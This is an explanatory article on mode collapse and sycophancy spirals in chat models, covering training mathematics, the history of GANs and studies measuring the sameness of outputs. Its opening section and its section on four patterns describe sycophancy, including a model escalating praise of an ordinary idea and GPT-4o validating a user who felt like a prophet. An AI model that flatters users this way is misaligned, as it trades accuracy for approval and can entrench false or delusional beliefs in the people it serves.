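# Mode collapse and sycophancy spirals in chat models

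## What mode collapse and sycophancy spirals are

Mode collapse and sycophancy spirals are two recurring failures of chat models, the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. In mode collapse, a model's answers to a prompt concentrate on one or a few possibilities, although many others would be as good. For example, in *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked a model for a joke about coffee five separate times, and each time it answered, "Why did the coffee file a police report? Because it got mugged!"

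Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, through agreement, praise or validation, at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. Suppose a user describes an ordinary idea for a scheduling app and the model calls it a breakthrough. Encouraged, the user proposes a grander version, which the model describes as a new field of research, and a few messages later they are discussing patents. This is a sycophancy spiral, a feedback process in which user and model each build on the other's last message, so that agreement and conviction grow over many turns (a turn is one message by one party). A sycophancy spiral that leaves the user highly confident of a false belief is a delusional spiral.

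### How a chat model produces a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Teaching slides from Stanford describe text generation as two steps. The model computes a probability for each possible next token from all the text so far, and then the program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is the step known as sampling. The new token joins the text and the cycle repeats. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product:

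P(reply) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

Small differences in token probability compound quickly. If every token in a forty-token reply has a probability of 99%, the same reply comes out word for word about two times in three. At 60% per token, it comes out roughly once in 750 million tries.

Temperature, written τ, is a setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before the model samples from them. It raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 78%, 20% and 2%, and a temperature of 2 to about 47%, 33% and 19%. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token. Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024) warn in *Text Generation* that peaked distributions give repetitive text and flat ones incoherent text.

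In a conversation, "all the text so far" includes every earlier message from both sides. Anthropic's developer guide, *Using the Messages API*, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the developer sends the full history with each request. (A beta option lets Anthropic's servers store the history for a short time, but little else changes.) The guide adds that developers can make up earlier assistant messages that Claude never wrote. The model works from the transcript, whoever wrote it. An over-enthusiastic reply on the second turn is therefore part of the input to the fourth, and the conversation can drift a long way without any change to the model.

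### How developers turn a text predictor into a chat model

The probabilities come from training, which happens in stages. Developers train a base model only to predict text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares a base model with a chat model on the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and assorted calendar facts, as a web page might. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

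Post-training is the later training that makes this difference. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict example answers token by token, as it learned to predict web text. People or other models write the examples.

In preference training, the next stage, raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these judgements to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. In the standard Bradley-Terry version, the difference between two scores gives the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other. Equal scores mean 50%, and a one-point lead means about 73%. In reinforcement learning, the chat model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human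 feedback (RLHF). A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the chat model directly on the pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. Many developers now add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

A reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a chat model that chases its score too hard can end up writing nonsense. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, a term that charges the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the version from before reinforcement learning. Training looks for the model π that maximises

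average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)].

Here y ranges over the possible answers, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets the penalty per unit of distance. Lambert notes that the penalty is large where the new model often gives answers that the reference model rarely gave.

A model can still collapse if the gain in score outweighs the penalty. If the reference model tells five coffee jokes equally often and the new model tells only one, the distance is log 5, about 1.6, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.16. Telling the favourite joke every time then beats telling all five equally if it scores more than 0.16 above the average of the five. The favourite may score higher without being a better joke. Zhang and colleagues point to typicality bias, the tendency of human raters to prefer familiar, predictable text to equally good but less usual text.

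### Where the term "mode collapse" comes from

The term "mode collapse" is older than chat models and was first used for generative adversarial networks (GANs), image generators in which two networks train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator tries to tell those images from real ones. The paper that introduced the method, *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), warned of "the Helvetica scenario", in which the generator turns too many different random inputs into the same output. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) listed a generator that always produces the same output among the main ways GANs fail.

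In statistics, a mode is a peak of a distribution. The distribution of real images has many peaks, and *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) says mode collapse gets its name because a collapsed generator produces samples from only a few of them. *An Introduction to Image Synthesis with Generative Adversarial Nets* (2018) illustrates this with handwritten digits. A generator may draw only one of the ten digits, or it may draw all ten but each in a single handwriting style.

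Total collapse was rare in practice. According to *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), partial collapse was the common form, with pictures that shared a colour or texture, or showed different views of the same dog. The tutorial suggests that the cause is the order in which the two networks are optimized. Training is supposed to find a generator that does well against the best possible discriminator, but it often behaves as though the discriminator were fixed. The generator then does best by turning every input into the one image the discriminator rates most likely to be real. The discriminator learns to reject that image, the generator switches to another, and the cycle repeats. People now use the same name for the symptom in chat models, although ordinary post-training doesn't involve this cycle.

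Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post by the pseudonymous researcher janus on 8 November 2022, popularised the phrase for language models. It compared two OpenAI models: davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. When asked "are bugs real?", the tuned model repeatedly gave nearly the same noncommittal reply at temperature 1, with many tokens assigned a probability above 99%. When janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci's choices were spread fairly evenly, with a slight lean towards 42, while the tuned model strongly favoured 97.

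Raising the sampling temperature didn't undo the damage, as it should have if tuning had merely lowered the effective temperature. At 1.4 the replies hardly changed, and at 1.9 they became incoherent, after following the usual template up to that point. In another test, janus overwrote some words partway through a reply and let the model continue. The text accommodated the change and then, in most cases, returned to the same ending, that it is up to the individual to decide. *Mysteries of mode collapse* calls such endings "attractors", a term from the study of dynamical systems. An attractor state is the equivalent for conversations, a pattern of content or style that they settle into from many different starting points. The post also includes an example that janus heard from Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI. Researchers there had accidentally trained a model too hard on a reward for positive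 sentiment, and whatever story it began, it ended up describing a wedding party.

The post's original title wrongly blamed RLHF for the behavior of text-davinci-002. Later the same month, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* reported that OpenAI had used a different method on this model. OpenAI's documentation, which a reader linked under the update, describes it as supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model-written samples that raters had given 7 out of 7. RLHF may still have influenced the model indirectly, since OpenAI's Jan Leike said that the samples came from a mix of previously trained models but did not say how OpenAI had trained them.

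A follow-up in March 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The model no longer fixated on 97, and the base model was not consistently the most varied across the prompts tested. The writer Gwern was unconvinced, having found that text-davinci-003 wrote far narrower poetry than its predecessor. Gwern argued that a measure that looks at one token at a time would miss this, because a model can vary its wording and still end every story with a wedding. This objection is hard to answer, since the follow-up mostly measured the spread of a single token, the number. The observations janus made of text-davinci-002 still hold, but the first explanation of them does not. Writers now attribute mode collapse to post-training in general. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), for instance, describes it as a side effect of alignment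 in which models increasingly favour a narrow set of responses.

### Model collapse is a different problem

Mode collapse is different from model collapse, the decay that can occur when developers train new models on text or images that older models generated. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes how the next model usually overfits to frequent patterns, getting better at common cases and worse at rare ones. Model collapse takes at least two rounds of training to see, while mode collapse can be present in a single model that was not trained on synthetic text.

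The literature does not reliably distinguish mode collapse from model collapse. The GAN survey with the handwritten digits sometimes uses "model collapse" for mode collapse. *Position* (2025) reviewed twenty-eight prominent papers on model collapse and found several conflicting definitions, one of which, the loss of particular modes of the real data, is sometimes called "mode collapse". The two problems may also be linked. *Generative AI mode collapse* argues that so much ChatGPT output has spread across the internet and into competitors' training data that even models without RLHF imitate its sameness.

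*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) studies a different process, in which a model in use repeatedly processes its own output while its parameters stay fixed. The variety of the text can increase or decrease. A long conversation is closer to this process than to model collapse.

### Four patterns that people run together

Complaints that a chatbot is repetitive or a flatterer cover four different things, and they differ in when they can appear.

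Mode collapse proper is sameness across separate conversations, and it is present from the first reply. Each user sees one good answer, so the loss of variety shows only across many outputs, as *Generative AI mode collapse* observes. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared 13 models on 15 tasks, using Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers release a copy from every stage of post-training. It traced the loss to the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and ruled out step-by-step reasoning before answering as the source.

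In a repetition loop, the model keeps repeating the same words, structure or theme within one text or conversation. Base models do this too. The follow-up to janus's post had davinci continue a story in the style of an internet forum, and three of the ten continuations got stuck, one of them on repeated accusations, back and forth, of being a slave to the status quo. Training affects how prone a model is to loops, but a loop can start only once there is some text to repeat.

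A model can be sycophantic in a single answer, without a long build-up. In April 2025 a user told the newly updated GPT-4o that they felt like both a god and a prophet. The reply, as Lambert quotes it, began "That's incredibly powerful." Lambert attributes this to training on preference data that gives too much weight to being supportive.

A sycophancy spiral is agreement that grows over the turns of a conversation. It depends on the user's replies, so tests that score one model reply at a time can't detect it. OpenAI conceded something close to this about the same update. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company's statement that it had focused on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how users' interactions "evolve over time". Training still matters, because a model's existing lean towards agreement helps start the spiral.

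Product features such as ChatGPT's memory can carry details about a user from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that memory made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

A trait is a disposition that appears consistently across topics, situations and separate conversations. A model's recurrent failure could be a trait in this sense, or it could occur only when a conversation takes a certain course.

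## Why training concentrates a model on a few answers

Mode collapse is present from a model's first reply, so training must cause it. Researchers disagree about whether to blame the reinforcement learning objective, raters' preferences, or the examples developers use for fine-tuning.

### What reward training aims for

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has an exact solution, which shows how a model would answer if training worked perfectly. Training maximises the objective from the last section, which for a single prompt is

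J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)],

where R(y) is the reward for answer y. The probabilities have to sum to one. Adding a multiplier λ for this constraint, and setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero, gives

R(y) − β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] − β − λ = 0.

Solving for π(y), and collecting everything that is the same for all answers in a constant Z, gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z.

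The optimal model multiplies each answer's probability in the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. In the earlier example of five equally common coffee jokes, if β is 0.1 and one joke scores 0.2 more than the other four, the optimal model tells that joke about 65% of the time. If the joke scores 0.5 more, its share rises to 97%.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work out what this means for variety by comparing two answers. The constant Z cancels, which leaves

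log [π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + [R(y₁) − R(y₂)] / β.

Dividing rewards by a small β magnifies the differences between them. Take two answers that are equally likely in the reference model and whose rewards differ by 0.1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters pick the higher-reward answer about 52.5% of the time. With β at 0.1, the optimal model gives that answer 2.7 times as often as the other. With β at 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the odds are e^100 to one, or about 2.7 × 10^43.

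The same arithmetic applies when raters disagree. If 60% of them prefer one answer and 40% the other, the reward gap is log 1.5, about 0.41. With β at 0.1, training turns a reference model that gave the two answers equally often into one that gives the majority's answer about 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves a general result of this kind for RLHF and DPO, and concludes that they vastly over-represent the majority.

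However, when two answers receive exactly the same reward, as two correct solutions to a mathematics problem usually do, the last term is zero. The answers then keep the relative odds they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β. If the reference model uses one method 99 times as often as another, so does the optimal model. Weakening the penalty makes both methods more likely relative to wrong answers, but it doesn't change the ratio between them.

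GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. They trained it to write either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. The untrained model favored 1. Across several penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only a single number, usually 1. The optimum under the formula would have kept the original odds, so these runs collapsed more than the formula implies.

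Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on the path that training takes. In their simplified model, which has no KL penalty, the odds between answers i and j change over time as

d/dt log (p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j,

where p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the average reward. Suppose a model writes 1 on 30% of tries, 2 on 10%, and something wrong on the other 60%. The average reward is 0.4, so both right answers have an advantage of 0.6. But the push towards 1 is 0.18 and the push towards 2 is only 0.06, because the model writes 1 three times as often. The lead of 1 therefore grows. The growth slows as wrong answers disappear and the advantages shrink, but nothing in the equation reverses it.

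A KL penalty pulls the model's probabilities back towards those of the reference model, so Sinha and colleagues go too far in concluding that collapse is unavoidable whatever the regularisation. But a weak penalty pulls only slightly, which would explain the runs that overshot.

Chance also matters, because reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model happens to write. A solution with a 1% chance of appearing in each attempt has about a 15% chance of appearing at least once in a batch of 16, while one with a 30% chance per attempt almost always appears. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) calls this selection bias, and proves that a correct answer is more likely to gain from training if it was likely to begin with.

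### Why a KL penalty does not guarantee variety

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) draw the opposite conclusion from the same formula. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, they train one model to write subtly wrong steps of mathematical reasoning and another to catch them, with a KL penalty on both. They argue in an appendix that the penalty prevents mode collapse. An exponential is never zero, so if the reference model gives every answer some probability, the optimal model does too.

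The proof is correct, but it rules out only a probability of exactly zero. It still allows an answer to have odds of one to 10^43, which are so low that a model producing a billion answers a second since the Big Bang would almost certainly never have given that answer. Language models compute their token probabilities with the softmax function, which never gives exactly zero, so no language model could collapse by this standard, with or without a penalty.

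A more useful test is how often two independent answers to the same prompt match. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures this with the collision probability, C = Σ p(y)², where p(y) is the probability of answer y. Its inverse, 1/C, is an effective number of answers. A model that tells five jokes equally often has an effective number of 5. A model that tells one joke 99.9% of the time and another 0.1% of the time has an effective number of 1.002, even though it can produce two jokes.

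A strong enough penalty keeps the model close to the reference model but lowers the quality of its answers. GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two good answers that have rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, where the reference model gives the lower-scoring one nearly seven times as often. The optimal model is equally likely to give either answer when the penalty strength, β, is about 0.132. As β rises above that value, the lower-scoring answer becomes the more likely of the two, and poor answers also become more common. Below that value, the higher-scoring answer is more likely, by about ten billion to one at β = 0.01.

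### Raters who prefer familiar text

So far, answers of equal merit have earned equal scores. Zhang and colleagues doubt that raters score this way, and cite a good deal of psychology in support, such as the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like what they have often seen. They model typicality bias by adding a term to the reward:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y).

Here r_true is the real merit of the answer, and its log-probability in a base model stands in for how familiar the text is. The weight α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the optimum turns the extra term into a power of π_ref, because exp(α log π_ref(y) / β) equals π_ref(y)^(α/β). The result is

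π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

If α is positive, γ is greater than 1, so raising the probabilities to the power γ shifts the odds between equally good answers towards whichever was already more likely.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether α is positive using HelpSteer, a dataset in which each answer has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer that was more predictable to a base model tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B to measure predictability and at 0.65 using GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An increase of one standard deviation in predictability raised an answer's odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 42% to 47%. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness,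 the estimates of α fell slightly, to 0.46 and 0.49.

They also ran a cruder check on four other preference datasets with five base models. The preferred answer was the more predictable one in roughly 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the model.

The bias looks real, though its size is less certain. Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or organisation, and clear writing may well be more predictable, so part of α could reflect quality that the correctness rating doesn't capture. One of the four extra datasets, UltraFeedback, also contains judgements by GPT-4 rather than people.

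For example, with α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, γ is 6.7. If the reference model tells one joke three times as often as another that is just as good, the bias could raise the odds from 3:1 to 3^6.7:1, or roughly 1,600:1.

That figure is only illustrative, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-likelihood per token, while the formula needs the log-probability of the whole answer. For two jokes of 20 tokens each, the fitted α must be divided by 20, giving about 0.03, and the odds then rise only from 3:1 to about 4:1. With a much weaker penalty (β = 0.001), the corrected α would still produce odds of around 10^14 to one, so the effect of typicality bias by itself depends heavily on the strength of the penalty.

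Models now do much of the rating that people used to do, so it matters whether they share people's bias toward predictable text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) followed two open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through post-training and tested each version both as a writer of very short stories and as a judge of pairs of stories. The writing became more predictable, but the judging hardly changed. When the researchers asked which story was better, no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point. The study used only ten writing prompts, so growth of up to about 5 points remains possible for the pairs that differed most in predictability.

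So a model's writing can become less varied without a matching change in the writing it prefers. However, these judges had other problems. When asked which story was more *creative*, one version of Zephyr chose a story with its words scrambled over the original 87% of the time.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

The formulas describe where training would end up but give little indication of how far real training gets. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* measured this on Olmo 3. Its 13 models, each with about 7 billion parameters, are the base model and three lines of models trained from it. The Think models reason step by step before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. Both lines went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

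Each model wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, which included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions about values. A separate model converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Variety is the average distance between these lists for answers to the same prompt. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the tasks.

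| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The two main lines, Think and Instruct, went through the same sequence of methods but lost variety at different stages, most likely because their training data differed. The Think models learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions written by only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which left little variety for DPO to remove. The Instruct models learned from a broader mix of sources and lost less variety in fine-tuning but more in DPO.

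The comparison is imperfect because the developers started the Instruct fine-tuning from the already fine-tuned Think model rather than the base model. The figure of −38 therefore combines a large loss with a partial recovery. On the median task, the broader data restored 40% of what the Think model had lost. The two lines also ended with nearly the same amount of variety, so broader data seems to have affected when variety disappeared more than how much remained.

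The RL-Zero models are evidence against the view that reinforcement learning is the main cause of lost variety. They were trained without a KL penalty, yet they kept 93% of the base model's variety. This may be partly because many of the rewards were for checkable tasks, where correct answers all score the same and can displace one another only through the feedback that Sinha and colleagues describe. The models' performance also stayed close to the base model's. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they got 50% to 61% right on the first try, against 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. Their stories won about half of the comparisons with the base model's, while those of the finished Think and Instruct models won more than 97%.

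The loss of variety is easy to miss because wording can become more varied while meaning becomes less so. On the story-writing task, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the Think model, while the variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Sixteen stories from the Think model would use many different phrases to tell much the same story. Across all tasks, the effective number of distinct answers among 16 fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8.

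Some of this loss is welcome, because wrong answers add variety, and a model that stops making mistakes will seem less diverse. To account for this, the study repeated its measurement on correct answers alone, for six tasks with checkable answers. Where variety also fell among correct answers, fewer mistakes could not fully explain the loss.

The share of real narrowing was 83% on IFEval (a test of following precise instructions), between 57% and 64% on the mathematics tasks, and 38% and under 10% on two sets of programming problems, MBPP and HumanEval respectively. Even on HumanEval, the Think model's correct solutions were much alike in structure. Stories and questions of value have no answer key, so their loss of variety can't be split this way. The Think models lost 78% of their variety on PRISM, a set of prompts about values and contested topics, where the missing answers are hard to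 describe as errors.

Even where accuracy improves, narrowing reduces the benefit of majority voting, a common technique that samples many answers and takes the most frequent one. On GSM8K, voting over sixteen answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but the Think model's by only 0.4, because the Think model's answers were nearly identical. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, voting made every model worse because the most frequent answer was often the misconception.

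### Does fine-tuning or preference training do more harm?

Researchers have disagreed about the cause since at least 2024, when *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that supervised fine-tuning and reward training affect different kinds of variety. Newer results conflict, sometimes on the same models.

Zephyr is the best example. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions from three versions of the model and grouped the answers by their overlap in wording. The share of questions on which all ten answers fell into a single group was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after fine-tuning and 4% after DPO. The paper names DPO as the main cause. But the average number of groups per question fell about as much in fine-tuning (from 9.28 to 8.63) as in DPO (from 8.63 to 8.01), which gives less reason to single out DPO.

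Nik Khah and Bahreini used the same three versions of Zephyr and got a different answer. The stories were 24.9% less surprising per token to an unrelated base model after fine-tuning and still 24.0% less surprising after DPO, so by this measure the whole change came in fine-tuning. The results are compatible because this test measures how predictable each story is on its own, while the other measures how often answers to a question resemble each other. Neither measures variety of meaning, which is the kind of variety Olmo 3 lost most. A claim that a training stage causes mode collapse therefore needs to specify the measure as well as the model.

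*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) also puts most of the change early. It finds that answers to open-ended questions are already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, and suggests that the similarity may start in the base model.

### Fine-tuning copies the variety of its examples

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't use a reward, but it can also concentrate a model on a few answers. It minimises the average of −log π(y) over the example answers, and a flexible enough model does this best by giving each answer as often as it appears in the data for that prompt. If five coffee jokes appear equally often for the same prompt, the loss is lowest when the model tells all five equally often. But if the data contain only one answer per prompt, the loss is lowest when the model gives that answer every time, even if a dozen others would have been as good.

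*When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) tested this on board games, where several moves can be equally strong. Ordinary fine-tuning made a model more accurate, but often reduced the variety of its moves more than the gain in accuracy required. Training on several of the best moves for each position restored some of the variety with little change in playing strength. Small deterministic games are very different from conversation, but the number of equally good answers is known.

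Fine-tuning can also leave a model too varied. Skobelev and colleagues compare a model with the people it should imitate by dividing the model's collision probability by theirs. A ratio above 1 means that the model repeats itself more than people do, and a ratio below 1 means that it repeats itself less. The expected ratio after fine-tuning on a limited sample is

1 + (variance + squared bias + alignment) / C(target).

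Variance is how much the model's probabilities would differ from one sample of data to another, and bias is how far off they are on average. Both push towards repetition. The alignment term can push either way, depending on whether the errors add probability to answers that are already common or take it away from them. When the researchers trained thousands of small models from scratch on an artificial language, those with the least data were too varied.

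Existing chat models showed the same mixture. On a set of programming problems, two Gemma models wrote solutions that were more alike than those of human programmers, while two Qwen models wrote solutions that were less alike. The four ratios comparing models with humans ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and fine-tuning on human solutions moved all of them towards 1.

Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 (1 is the human level) on three large opinion surveys. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started closest to 1, but a small amount of fine-tuning made it worse, with a ratio of 2.22 on one survey. With more than roughly 3,000 fine-tuning examples, every model was within 10% of the human level on every survey.

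This is good evidence that fine-tuning doesn't inherently narrow a model's answers. But the survey data contained many people's answers to each question, in the proportions people gave them. Post-training data for assistants often contain one polished answer per prompt, and a model that matches such data perfectly will give equally uniform answers.

### How the causes combine

One controlled experiment suggests that the training method matters less than whether the training signal is one-sided. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one side of six cultural contrasts, such as individualism versus collectivism. Under supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, two topics kept out of training. DPO and RLHF, each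 tested on one model, had a similar effect.

The models also became worse at taking the other side when explicitly told to, and in DPO and RLHF a weaker penalty increased this decline. In most of the failures, the model could no longer identify which answer matched the instruction. A model that defaults to a narrow set of answers can thus lose the ability to give others on request, although further training on identifying the matching answer restored much of that ability.

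The three explanations for mode collapse also fit into one formula. In ordinary RLHF the reference model is the fine-tuned model, π_SFT, while typicality bias favours text that is likely in the base model, π_base. Putting the biased reward into the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_SFT(y) · π_base(y)^(α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β).

The first factor depends on the fine-tuning examples, the second on the raters' taste, and the third on real differences in merit. The objective's β sets how strongly the second and third count. Because the factors multiply, evidence for one cause is not evidence against another. If fine-tuning has narrowed a model's answers, the model stays narrow when rewards are equal across answers, and typicality bias usually narrows it further.

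Zhang and colleagues call mode collapse "an inherent property of preference data", but Olmo's Think line lost 62% of its variety before it reached the preference stage. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 also collapsed after supervised fine-tuning alone, though raters had helped to choose the examples. The optimum of reinforcement learning can't explain either case, and fine-tuning examples can't account for the further 23 points that the Instruct line lost in DPO.

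## How alike chat models' answers are, and how much variety can be recovered

A single answer can't show mode collapse, so researchers always measure it by giving a model the same prompt many times, each time in a fresh conversation, and comparing the answers. Studies differ mainly in what they count as the same answer.

### Three ways to measure sameness

Exact match counts two answers as the same only if the text is identical. This works for one-word answers but not for stories, which almost never match word for word.

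Embedding distance compares the meanings of answers, as in the Olmo 3 measurements in the last section. The cosine similarity of two embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the texts) is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if they are unrelated. Researchers average this similarity over all pairs of answers and often report one minus the average as a diversity score.

The third approach sorts answers into groups by their main idea and calculates an effective number of ideas. The last section calculated this number as the inverse of the collision probability. Another common version, exp(−Σ p log p), where p is the share of answers in each group, gives more weight to rare ideas.

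These measures can disagree. Suppose one model writes ten metaphors for time, all about rivers, and every pair has a similarity of 0.80. Another writes eight river metaphors, one about a thief and one about a weaver. Its river metaphors are worded more alike, so pairs of them score 0.86, while pairs with different ideas score 0.70. Of its 45 pairs, 28 share an idea and 17 do not, so its average is also 0.80.

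| Measure | Ten rivers | Eight rivers, a thief and a weaver |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct texts | 10 | 10 |
| Average similarity | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Effective number of ideas | 1 | 1.9 |

Both models look perfectly varied when measured by exact match and equally repetitive when measured by embedding distance. Only counting the ideas shows a difference between them, and that count depends on a person or model sorting the answers sensibly.

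### The "Artificial Hivemind" and its critics

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used embeddings to measure how similar models' answers to ordinary requests are. They collected 26,070 open-ended queries from WildChat, a public log of chatbot conversations, and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them, describing 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered each query 50 times at temperature 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a model's answers to a query was above 0.8.

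Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing what varied answers would score. Jiang and colleagues compare it with randomly paired answers from the whole pool, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same prompt would score higher than that. Jiang's group shared answers from 43 models with them, and they looked at pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between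 20% and 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers separated the ideas.

Jiang and colleagues found 61% of pairs above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to add variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so the data do show sameness, but much less than the comparison with unrelated answers suggests.

The two groups also disagree about the study's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers in two dimensions and saw two regions, one of rivers and one of weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to. In the answers that Jiang's group had shared, 90% used a river and 3% used weaving. The rest used many different images.

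Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 new answers from 15 models, and 80.5% of them mentioned a river. The effective number of images was 6.2 for the whole set but 1.9 among answers that gave a single metaphor. The figure for the whole set was higher because 132 answers offered several metaphors. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

Neither study compares models' answers with people's, and people have likened time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowd workers but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

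### One word from each of 105 models

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asks models for single words, which avoids having to decide what counts as similar. The October 2026 edition gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers about trees, and "hammer" 95% of those about tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. When asked to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. An earlier edition, with runs from July, covered 44 models.

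The pattern persisted without the one-word limit, and 95% of the replies about trees still gave oak first. Painters were an exception, as the most common answer changed from Picasso to Vincent van Gogh in the longer replies.

Psychologists have long asked people to list members of everyday categories, and Parikh also compared the models' answers with people's in 20 matching categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's first responses. For example, 31% of people named oak first when asked for trees. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories. Countries were one of the two exceptions. The people were American students, and 66% of them named the United States, while the models spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others.

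The comparison is inexact because the students wrote lists in about 2004, and Parikh took the first item on each. Pooling eight answers from every model also mixes repetition within a model with agreement between models. But the gap remained when only each model's most frequent answer was counted. Over the 14 categories with full human data, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people.

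A model can answer differently from other models and still give the same answer every time. Asked to name a cheese, Claude Fable 5 said gouda in all eight tries, while most models said cheddar. Models that don't give the most common answer also tend to share a second choice. When the condiment named wasn't ketchup, it was mustard 91% of the time.

### Why different companies' models converge

The census rules out a preference for common words as the main reason models' answers are so alike. If models chose among the observed answers in proportion to each word's frequency in English, the favourite would take about 12% of answers on average, but it took 63%. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", yet it accounted for only 4 of 828 vegetables.

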